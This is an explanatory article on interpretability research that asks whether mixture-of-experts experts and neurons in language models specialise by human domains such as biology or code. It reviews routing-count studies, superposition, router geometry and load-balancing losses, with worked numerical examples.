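# Whether experts and neuron groups in language models correspond to human domains such as biology or code

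## Experts, neurons and what it means to specialise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Many of the largest ones now use a design called mixture of experts, in which much of the network is split into parallel sub-networks, or "experts", and only a few of them run on each piece of text. This saves computation, because at each step the model uses only a small part of what it stores. The design has also led many people to picture each expert as covering a different area of human knowledge, with one for biology and another for code.

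That picture reached a wide audience in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model of this kind. *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?* (2025), a New York Times explainer reprinted in The Star, described a system split into separate networks for poetry, programming, biology and physics, perhaps a hundred in all. Live Science gave a similar account, with submodels that each specialise in a task or a type of data. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present separate sets of experts for mathematics, law and biology as the conventional intuition, and argue against it.

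Whether experts and neuron groups in language models correspond to human domains is an empirical question. It is harder to answer than it looks, partly because "the biology expert" can mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some understanding of how the models work.

### Tokens, hidden states and neurons

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, called the hidden state. This vector starts out fixed for that token, and every layer then adds another vector to it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls the running total the residual stream. Each part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

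Each layer adds to the hidden state twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. The feed-forward network could not tell a biology text from a prison memoir by the word "cell" alone. It can respond to the subject of a passage only because attention has already mixed some of the passage into the hidden state.

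In the notation of *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), the feed-forward network turns its input *x* into an intermediate vector *h*, and each entry of *h* is one neuron. To compute a neuron's value, called its activation, the network takes two weighted sums of *x*, passes one through a smooth gating function, and multiplies the result by the other. The activation can be positive or negative. The network then multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds up the results. We can therefore ask separately what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream when it does.

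In a dense model, the older design, the whole feed-forward network runs on every token.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with *N* smaller ones side by side. A router, which is usually just one learned matrix, multiplies the input *x* and produces a score for each expert. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, converts scores into positive weights, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

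$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here *T* is the set of *k* chosen experts, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. The other experts do not run.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts and *k* = 2, and the hidden state for the token "enzyme" is only two numbers long, (2, 1). (Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and the layer rescales them first.) The router's matrix has one row per expert: (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each row by the hidden state gives scores of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, so the layer picks experts 1 and 3. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns 2 and 1 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (0.2, 0.2) and expert 3 outputs (−1, 3), the weighted sum is about (−0.12, 0.95). Adding it to the residual stream moves the hidden state from (2, 1) to about (1.88,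 1.95).

Expert 1 got nearly three quarters of the weight in this example, but expert 3's contribution is about four times as long. This can happen in real models too. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and that its output may still be close to zero. Counting how often an expert is selected therefore doesn't measure how much it contributes.

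Models calculate the weights differently. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies, the layer rescales the chosen experts' weights to sum to 1, as in the toy example. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a version that applies softmax to all the experts' scores before choosing. The toy scores would then give the chosen experts weights of 0.61 and 0.22, and the remaining 0.17 would be assigned to experts that do not run.

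Experts are feed-forward networks, so they contain neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, split a layer's output into contributions from individual neurons. Each contribution is the weight given to the neuron's expert, multiplied by the neuron's activation and its output vector. Evidence about experts and evidence about neurons therefore concern the same sum, grouped by expert or by neuron.

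Some designs add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. DeepSeek introduced them to hold common knowledge, hoping this would let the other experts specialise. The models that researchers examine vary considerably in size and in their use of shared experts. The first three rows below come from Wang, Xu and colleagues, and the Gemma figures come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

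| Model | Experts the router chooses from, per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 |

Newer models have far more experts. Qwen3-Coder-Next routes each token to 10 of 512 experts in a layer, and *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) traces the growth from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900 in Kimi K3. Each layer has its own set of experts, so the phrase "the biology expert" doesn't specify which layer that expert is in. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 6,144 experts across 48 layers, and a single token passes through 384 of them.

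The router is not given subject labels such as "biology". Its matrix is trained along with the rest of the network, mainly to improve next-token prediction. Without intervention, training tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. This penalty also affects how much routing differs between domains.

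### Polysemantic units and superposition

Doubts about whether a network's parts match human concepts began with neurons, before the current argument about experts. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them that stays small when the concepts seldom occur together. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, which is why much of the field turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, additional networks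 meant to separate the concepts.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* started from the standard view that neurons are polysemantic. Later work has seriously challenged that view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a mixture-of-experts model, where most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

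The 90% figure is loose, as Cammarata readily says, because it depends on what counts as one job. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both when the text asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, but it has one simple job if judged by what it adds. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

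Even if most neurons are readable, there may be a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Nor does a neuron having a single function imply that an expert has a single subject, since an expert contains many neurons.

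### Three meanings of "specialises in biology"

Someone who reports that expert 17 specialises in biology might mean that most of the text it receives is about biology, that most text about biology goes to it, or that the model would get worse at biology without it.

It is easy to run the first two together, but they are different fractions. The token mix is the share of an expert's tokens that come from biology. The routing rate is the share of biology's tokens that go to the expert. They are related as follows:

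token mix = routing rate × (biology's share of all tokens ÷ the share of all tokens that the expert processes)

If a layer with 128 experts and *k* = 8 processes a million tokens, and the router spreads its choices evenly, each expert processes 62,500 tokens. If 1% of the million tokens come from biology texts, an expert that received all 10,000 of them would have a routing rate of 100% but a token mix of 16%, because most of the tokens it processed would come from other texts. If routing is uneven, a rarely used expert in the same layer might process only 1,000 tokens, 900 of them from biology. Its token mix of 90% would make it look like the biology expert, but 91% of biology tokens would never reach it.

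So a well-balanced layer of this size cannot contain an average-sized expert that receives mostly biology unless biology makes up more than about 3% of the text. The token mix also depends on the text the researcher chose. Doubling the amount of biology raises its share of the tokens for every expert that handles any biology, even though the model is unchanged. The routing rate avoids this problem, but because eight experts process each token, several can have a high routing rate for biology at once, and those same experts may have equally high rates for law and code.

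Neither fraction shows whether the model needs the expert. In the toy layer, Expert 1 received the token and most of the weight but added rather little. An expert might also make a useful contribution that other experts could replace if it were removed. Testing this means removing the expert and measuring how much performance drops, on other subjects as well as the one in question, because removing an expert that handles commas would presumably hurt biology along with everything else. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers used a similar test. They looked at how sensitive a model is to losing its top experts, and took high sensitivity as a sign that the experts do not duplicate one another.

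The same distinctions apply to neurons in dense models, except that each neuron processes every token, so "receives mostly biology" has to become something like "fires strongly mostly on biology". Researchers very commonly name a neuron based on the tokens that activate it most. This method tests roughly this meaning and provides little evidence about the other two.

The term "biology token" is imprecise. It normally means a token from a text labelled as biology, and a fair number of those tokens are "the" and "of". Zhuo and colleagues raise the same problem for mathematics, where a word problem may be largely a story but counting by corpus treats every token as maths.

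### Four descriptions of what experts do

Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, as Lasy and colleagues observe, so each expert must handle several. Much of the current disagreement is about which topics share an expert, and whether topics are the right thing to look for.

Zhuo and colleagues describe domains divided into subfields. Within code, for example, one expert specialises in Java and another in front-end web pages. Herbst and colleagues describe narrower tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, while some earlier researchers tied routing to the type of token. Lasy and colleagues describe bundles of unrelated features, which they call superposed specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing follows the geometry of the hidden states, so that tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and that the resulting patterns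 are often hard to describe in human terms.

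## Counting which experts each domain uses

The oldest test for domain experts is to count how often a model uses each expert on texts from different domains. Researchers run texts from labelled sources, such as code from GitHub or abstracts from medical journals, through the model and record which experts the router picks for every token in every layer. If the model has a biology expert in the everyday sense, the router should pick that expert much more often for biology texts than for other texts.

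Judging whether a domain uses an expert "much more" requires a baseline. A router that picked *k* of *N* experts at random would send a share *k*/*N* of every domain's tokens to each expert. This chance level is 25% in a layer that picks two of eight experts, 12.5% in a layer that picks eight of 64, and about 3% in a layer that picks eight of 256. A routing rate of 30% is therefore barely above chance in the eight-expert layer but nearly ten times chance in the 256-expert layer.

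An expert can receive a domain's tokens at several times the chance rate and still mostly process tokens from other domains. Suppose that a layer routes each token to *k* = 8 of its 64 experts, and that biology makes up 3% of a corpus of one million tokens. An expert with an average load processes 125,000 tokens. If it receives half of the 30,000 biology tokens, its routing rate for biology is 50%, four times chance, and on a bar chart it would look like the biology expert. But those 15,000 tokens are only 12% of the tokens it processes, and the other 88% come from texts about something else.

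Both fractions in this example are four times what they would be without any preference: 50% against 12.5%, and 12% against 3%. They always match in this way, because rearranging the earlier relation between token mix and routing rate gives

routing rate ÷ expert's share of all tokens = token mix ÷ domain's share of all tokens

Lasy and colleagues call this number the expert's routing preference. An expert with an average load reaches its maximum preference when it receives every token of the domain. That maximum is 8 in the 8-of-64 layer and 4 in a 2-of-8 layer, so the possible range is smaller in models with a few large experts.

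### Mixtral and OLMoE

The best-known early count comes from Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral AI model with eight experts per layer, of which the router picks two. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) checked whether some experts had specialised in domains such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They used the Pile, a public collection of text divided by source, and looked at the first, middle and last of the model's 32 layers (numbered 0, 15 and 31).

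Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. In all three layers, the router assigned tokens to experts in almost the same proportions for research papers from arXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic maths problems, differed slightly. They attributed this to the data being artificial and covering little of natural language, so the difference may have little to do with mathematics as a subject.

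They did find other patterns in the routing. The router often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and did the same with the word "Question" in English text. It always assigned the indentation in code to the same experts. It also tended to choose the same expert for consecutive tokens. The table shows how often its first choice for one token was also its first choice for the next. Random assignment would give 12.5%.

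| Source | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| PubMed abstracts | 14.2% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| PhilPapers | 13.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GitHub | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| DM Mathematics | 14.1% | 28.4% | 19.7% |

If second choices count as well, chance rises to about 46%, and in layer 15 neighbouring tokens shared an expert 62% to 67% of the time. One very popular expert could cause some repetition, since neighbouring tokens would often both go to it, but it would need to take about 46% of all first choices to raise the first-choice repetition rate to 25%, and Mixtral's loads were much more even than that. So routing in the middle of the model depends on something that neighbouring tokens have in common. Topic could explain this, but so could grammar or formatting, and the rate is about the same for biology as for philosophy.

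Later that year, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) reported nearly the opposite in *OLMoE* for a model they had built. The model routes each token to 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, so an expert would receive 12.5% of tokens by chance. For arXiv and GitHub text, many experts had routing rates well above or well below that level. The first expert in layer 0 received almost 100% of arXiv tokens.

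The base rate matters here because arXiv supplied about 0.5% of OLMoE's training data, by Muennighoff and colleagues' counts. If an expert processed every arXiv token in training and an average number of tokens overall, only about 4% of its tokens would come from arXiv.

OLMoE used its experts much more evenly on C4, a large crawl of web pages. Muennighoff and colleagues took this as a sign that load balancing works as intended. The result is not very surprising. Web pages made up about 95% of the training data, so a penalty for uneven load across all the data is mostly a penalty for uneven load on web pages.

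They then ran the same count on Mixtral and found its experts close to chance in every layer and for every domain, much as Jiang and colleagues had. The disagreement therefore reflects a difference between the two models rather than between the groups' counting methods. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one dense network. Having only eight experts doesn't determine whether they specialize by domain. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts each. Most experts in the standard model were used roughly equally across domains. In the other, which had a different kind of router, a single expert in a middle layer received more than half of all tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

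### Opposite counts from the same models

By 2026 two groups had also reached opposite results by counting experts in the same models, versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One group found that domains used almost entirely the same experts, while the other found clear differences in which experts they used.

Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a typical pair of domains had nearly the same top experts. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law, and gave the questions to three models. For each domain they averaged the weight that the router gave to each expert, and listed the *k* experts with the highest averages. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity averaged about 0.87 in all three models.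 Two lists of eight score 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share about one expert.

They call the experts behind this overlap a standing committee. A member must be among the top *k* experts in more than 80% of the domains and have one of the best combinations of high average rank and consistent rank. Most layers have between one and four such experts. The strongest example is in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues think that committees handle syntax and the framing of questions, because words like "which", "suppose" and "the" are routed to them across domains. Technical terms were spread over many other experts, depending on context, so this explanation leaves some room for domain knowledge outside the committee.

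Zhou and colleagues studied six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and found that some experts were used more for particular domains. For each domain, they first identified the experts that held a disproportionate share of the neurons important only to that domain, then counted how often the models routed tokens from new text to them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16% of a layer's experts qualified for a given domain. Together, these experts received a share of routing that was 26 percentage points higher on their own domain than on other domains. The gap was 13.5 points in OLMoE and under 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. The same experts still served several domains, so they were not dedicated specialists.

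The choice of which tokens to count probably explains much of why Qwen3-30B-A3B can have both an invariant committee and a 26-point gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues read the router only at the last token of each prompt, unless they state otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:", and the model then has to produce a letter. If their prompts ended like this, the near-identical lists mostly show that the model picks an answer in the same way in biology and in law, and reveal rather little about how it reads the question.

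Their Gini coefficients fit this reading. The coefficient is 0 if every expert receives the same weight, and approaches 1 if a few experts receive nearly all the weight. If every prompt used the same *k* of *N* experts with equal weights, it would be 1 − *k*/*N*, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reported values are 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts make routing more concentrated, but the formula gives almost the same rise even if the router's behaviour doesn't change.

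They repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages, to check that the committees weren't a product of the exam format. Small committees appeared again, with between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, but most of their members were different experts. In the 14 layers where committees are listed for both kinds of text, the web-text and exam committees share one member in eight layers and none in the other six. In layer 19, for example, each committee has four members, and only expert 4 belongs to both. The web passages were grouped by language, so this check doesn't test subjects such as biology. The stable committee seems to be one for exam questions in English, whatever their subject.

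Another reason to be wary of counts that use only exam questions is that they give every domain the same format, which tends to make the domains look alike. Zhou and colleagues found that format affects which neurons matter most. Within the same subject or language, the most important neurons for multiple-choice inputs overlapped by about 35% with those for free-form generation, while two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% to 67%.

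Counting at every position of ordinary text can give a very different result. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and 500,000 tokens of Python code through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which picks 8 of 256 experts. The model used almost every expert on both kinds of text. For each layer, they listed the 64 experts used most on each kind. The two lists shared only about ten or eleven experts, while two random lists would share 16 on average, so the experts used most on code tend to be used less on Wikipedia.

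If the model kept only half of its experts, the 128 that code uses most would cover 81% of the routing on code, while the 128 that Wikipedia uses most would cover only 38%. The two distributions differed about two and a half times as much in the last layer as in the first.

Chen and Yao's result shows that experts can have strong preferences even when the overall load is balanced, because an expert can be used heavily for code and rarely for prose, yet have an average load across the two. But Wikipedia and Python differ in almost every way, including vocabulary, punctuation and layout, so strong separation between them doesn't imply that the model separates biology from law when both are in English prose.

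In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) also compared texts that differ in more than subject, including English books, French reading-comprehension questions and school maths problems. They counted how often DeepSeekMoE used each expert. The model picks 6 of 64 experts in addition to two shared ones, so each of the 64 would be picked 9.4% of the time by chance. In each domain, a few experts were picked far more often than that, and most showed little domain-specific activity. A few experts accounted for more than half of the routing decisions, but a total for each domain doesn't show whether the same experts stand out in, for example, French and maths.

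Lasy and colleagues ran the closest recent repeat of the Mixtral test. They passed about 10 million tokens from 16 of the Pile's sources through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and calculated the routing preference for each pair of expert and source in an early, a middle and a late layer. Some experts had strong spikes on sources such as GitHub or arXiv, but most pairs were close to 1, which means that the expert received the source's tokens at about the rate at which they occur in the corpus.

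Lasy and colleagues argue that if experts' domains matched the Pile's sources, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be many times the corpus rate. They found no such split, and count this as evidence against that form of domain specialisation. This seems right, but that form is strict. An expert's preferences, weighted by the size of each source, always average exactly 1, so some clustering around 1 is guaranteed. A layer in which many experts have a preference of 1.5 or 2 for some source would fit neither dedicated specialists nor routing unrelated to domain.

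### One label for a whole document

All of these counts use one label per document, but the router chooses experts separately for each token, so the counts can understate how specialized an expert is. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in biology texts are technical terms such as "enzyme", and a layer sends each token to 8 of its 64 experts. Suppose also that one of those experts receives every technical term, and receives the remaining tokens at the chance rate of 12.5%. Its routing rate for biology is then 10% plus 12.5% of the other 90%, or about 21%, which is only 1.7 times chance.

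The same mismatch can also make an expert look like a domain specialist when it isn't one. arXiv papers in the Pile are in LaTeX, which is full of backslashes and braces. An expert that handles such symbols will have a high routing rate for arXiv whatever the papers are about. Muennighoff and colleagues found that in the middle of OLMoE the same experts often process both arXiv and GitHub text, which share notation more than subject matter. They linked one of these experts to units of measurement. The Pile's sources are also broad. Lasy and colleagues call them only a coarse proxy for domains, and accept that the real boundaries might cut across them or depend on syntax.

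An early study, *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tested whether experts specialise by domain, task, position in the text or token. The clearest pattern was by token. The router sent a given token to the same few experts, regardless of the surrounding sentences. If this held in general, biology texts would use certain experts only because they contain certain words, and counting the experts each domain uses would measure little more than differences in vocabulary.

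Later studies found this mainly in early layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The experts chosen in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layers and less in later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's routers had not trained for long enough. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar change with depth when a model writes several programs from the same prompt. Different tokens in that shared context had a Jaccard overlap in experts of roughly 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in a middle layer, the latter about 14 times the random level. Token identity can't explain the overlap between different tokens, so the context must account for a good part of it.

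Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by looking only at token types that occur in all their domains. These tokens accounted for part of the sharing between domains. But even on these tokens, two samples from the same domain used more similar neurons than samples from different domains did. The experts apparently process a word like "the" somewhat differently in a medical text than in a computer program. Vocabulary therefore accounts for a large part of what a domain count measures, but probably not all of it.

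### Counting selections and measuring contributions

Counting selections also treats every selected expert equally, however little it adds to the hidden state. Wang, Xu and colleagues average the routing weights instead, which accounts for how heavily the router weights each expert but not for the size of the expert's output.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to measure experts' contributions in DeepSeekMoE by keeping only the expert with the highest weight. They compared the hidden state after that expert alone with the one after all six, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers. They concluded that the top expert contributes most and the other five contribute very little.

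The similarity figure is weak evidence for this, because both hidden states include the same residual stream, which may be much larger than anything the experts add. In the previous section's toy layer, the residual stream was (2, 1), and the top-weighted expert made the smaller contribution. Using that expert alone gives a hidden state of about (2.15, 1.15), while using both gives (1.88, 1.95). The cosine similarity between these hidden states is 0.95, but it falls to 0.61 if we compare only what the experts add.

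Their other test is more convincing. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only about 5% when DeepSeekMoE used one routed expert per layer instead of six. Its two shared experts kept running, which may help explain why the increase was so small.

Chen and Yao obtained a similar result in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when they changed how the model rescales its experts' weights. When the model uses four experts instead of eight, it normally rescales their weights to sum to 1, which makes each remaining expert's contribution larger than in training. With this rescaling, accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.65 percentage points. With a gentler rescaling, it fell by only 0.35 points, which their test could not distinguish from no loss. The model could therefore skip half of the experts that a selection count would include, with little effect on its exam answers.

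The router's choice of experts matters much more than the exact weights it gives them, even if the last few choices add little. Chen and Yao also ran tests that kept eight experts running. When they gave the router's eight choices equal weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 50%, and when they replaced those choices with eight random experts, it rose by 1,667%.

Measuring neurons' contributions directly separates domains more clearly than most expert counts do. Zhou and colleagues scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Some of the overlap within a domain arises because its texts use the same experts. But when Zhou and colleagues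 held the number of neurons from each expert fixed, same-domain samples still overlapped by 22 to 40 percentage points more than random picks within those experts would. An expert that the router selects for several domains can therefore contain some neurons that matter mainly for code and others that matter mainly for medicine.

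## Why some models separate domains and others mix them

Mixtral spreads every subject almost evenly over its experts, while some of OLMoE's experts receive several times an even share of arXiv or GitHub text. Researchers have attributed such differences to the geometry of the hidden states, the penalty for using experts unevenly, and the state of the network when training began. Some researchers have also trained models in ways that force groups to form by domain.

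### The router and the hidden state

A router has no information about a token except its hidden state, which it multiplies by a matrix *P*. For two tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, the scores therefore differ by

$$P h_1 - P h_2 = P(h_1 - h_2)$$

A matrix can stretch a vector only up to some maximum factor. So if two tokens have hidden states that are close together, their routing scores must be fairly close too, and the tokens will usually go to the same experts.

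Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick sharpen this into a bound that takes account of real data. Hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, so they treat the main directions separately from the rest. In words, the bound is:

distance between scores ≤ (router's maximum stretch along the main directions × distance between the hidden states along those directions) + whatever the remaining directions contribute

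The last term is small when the hidden states hardly differ in the remaining directions.

This explains how a router can separate biology from law without labels. If biology texts have hidden states that are similar to one another but different from those of legal texts, the router tends to send the two to different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked this in the middle layer of five models, using 100 passages of ordinary web text and 100 of mathematical web text. Passages with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Hidden states were less similar between an ordinary passage and a mathematical one than between two passages from the same source, which would account for the domain differences found in routing counts.

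In their abstract, they go further and call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Their plot contradicts the "necessary" half. For every pair of tokens in 16 web passages, they plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between router scores. The points form a triangle, because pairs with close hidden states have close scores, but pairs with distant hidden states have scores anywhere from close to far apart. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that different hidden states can activate similar experts.

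A router for 64 experts might use a matrix to turn a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores. The hidden state can then change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score, so two hidden states can be far apart in those directions and still get the same experts.

"Sufficient" is also only roughly right. The bound limits the scores, but the layer uses only the top *k* experts, so a small change in the scores can change which experts it picks. In the toy layer from the first section, the hidden state (1.01, 2) gives scores of 1.01, 1, 2 and 0.99, so the layer picks experts 1 and 3. The almost identical hidden state (0.99, 2) gives scores of 0.99, 1, 2 and 1.01, so the layer picks experts 3 and 4.

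Near-ties like this seem to be common in real models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 directions with the most variation, out of 2,048, and compared the rankings of experts before and after for 50,000 tokens of maths text. The first choice mostly stayed the same, but the sixth changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of those changes may only have swapped the fifth and sixth experts, leaving the chosen set the same. Chen and Yao's results also suggest the last few choices have rather little effect on the output.

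### What the geometry leaves open

A model will still have a biology expert if its hidden states cluster by subject and its router separates the clusters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make the more sceptical claim that routing follows similarities that people often can't describe, and they support it with several experiments.

The best-known study measured expert use in three mixture-of-experts models as they processed solutions to 30 maths competition questions, written by 60 different language models. For each solution, it listed the most-used experts, just enough to cover 80% of the routing, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. When two different models had written solutions to the same question, the lists overlapped by only about 60%. That is about the same as the overlap for one model's solutions to two different questions, and much lower than for one model's repeated attempts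 at a single question.

So routing depends about as much on which model wrote the solution as on the question. This makes a "combinatorics expert" less likely, but it is weak evidence about maths experts in general, because every text in the comparison is competition maths. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists are. If a layer used its experts evenly, a list covering 80% of the routing would contain 80% of the experts, and two random lists of that length would overlap by about 67%. If each list contained half the experts, the random overlap would be about 33%.

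Another experiment showed that unrelated texts can use the same experts in later layers. When gpt-oss-20b processed a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, its later layers used almost the same experts as for a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers barely affected how well the model predicted prompts. Once the model began to answer, the experts it used differed more from those used for the passage, and removing experts affected its predictions considerably.

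Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that this convergence occurs because later layers prepare the output, and gpt-oss-20b begins almost every answer with the same few words of analysis, whatever the subject. Removing the chat template, the fixed wrapper around each prompt, reduced the convergence, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't reason at length before answering showed nothing comparable. The convergence therefore looks more like an effect of format than a general property of deep layers. Wang, Xu and colleagues may have seen something similar when they found the same experts at the end of exam questions on every subject.

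Counts taken only from prompts can also hide differences in expert use. The model Ling-mini used nearly the same experts while reading pairs of prompts that differed in topic, style or language. During the answers, expert use diverged for some pairs but not others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that specialisation is a property of the hidden states and not of the routing architecture. That seems too strong, because a router that is unaffected by 1,984 of the hidden states' 2,048 directions can respond only to differences along the other 64. The hidden states might separate biology from law very clearly, but the two subjects will still share experts if the directions that distinguish them don't affect the router's output.

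The small models in *ReMoE* show that the router's design can affect whether domains separate. Both models trained on the same data, but the one that separated domains replaced top-*k* selection with a rule that runs every expert whose score is positive. *ReMoE* attributes the separation to the smoother training signal and the freedom to use more experts on some tokens than on others, though the comparison doesn't separate these two causes. The result is compatible with the geometric bound, because the hidden states may also have differed between the models, but it means that geometry alone won't explain why one model separates domains and another mixes them.

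### Balancing over a few sequences or over many

The most common load-balancing loss is

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of routing choices that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert *i* before it picks the top *k*. Developers multiply *L* by a small weight and add it to the next-token loss. Under perfect balance every *f*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ equals 1/*N*, and *L* is 1. It rises when the experts with the most tokens also have the highest probabilities.

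Because *f*ᵢ is a count, a tiny change in the router usually leaves it unchanged. The training signal therefore passes only through *P*ᵢ. It pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to that expert's *f*ᵢ, so it pushes hardest on the most popular experts.

The effect of this loss on domain separation depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a layer has four experts and picks one per token, with experts 1 and 2 handling code and experts 3 and 4 handling English prose. On a batch that contains only code, *f* is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If *P* is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), then *L* = 4 × (0.225 + 0.225) = 1.8. Training reduces *L* by moving probability from experts 1 and 2 to experts 3 and 4, which works directly against the separation of code from prose.

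On a batch that is half code and half prose, every *f*ᵢ is 0.25. The probabilities always sum to 1, so *L* = 4 × 0.25 × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄) = 1 whatever their individual values. *L* therefore does not push the probabilities in any direction, even though each code document still uses only two of the four experts.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the formula also fails in the other direction, because the loss can't correct uneven token counts if the experts' average probabilities are equal. Suppose one of two experts receives 90% of tokens, with a probability of 0.51 on each, and has a probability of 0.41 on the rest. Its average probability is 0.5, so *L* is 1, the same as under perfect balance.

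Large training runs split each global batch of hundreds of sequences into micro-batches that fit on one processor or a small group of them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, observed that most open-source training software computed the load-balancing loss inside each micro-batch and averaged the results. A micro-batch may hold only a few sequences, often all from one domain. If they are all code, the loss penalises the router for sending most of their tokens to the same few experts.

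They fix this by having the processors share their counts, so that *f*ᵢ describes the global batch. This requires sending only one number per expert. If the processors together can't hold the whole global batch at once, a running total of counts from successive micro-batches gives a close approximation.

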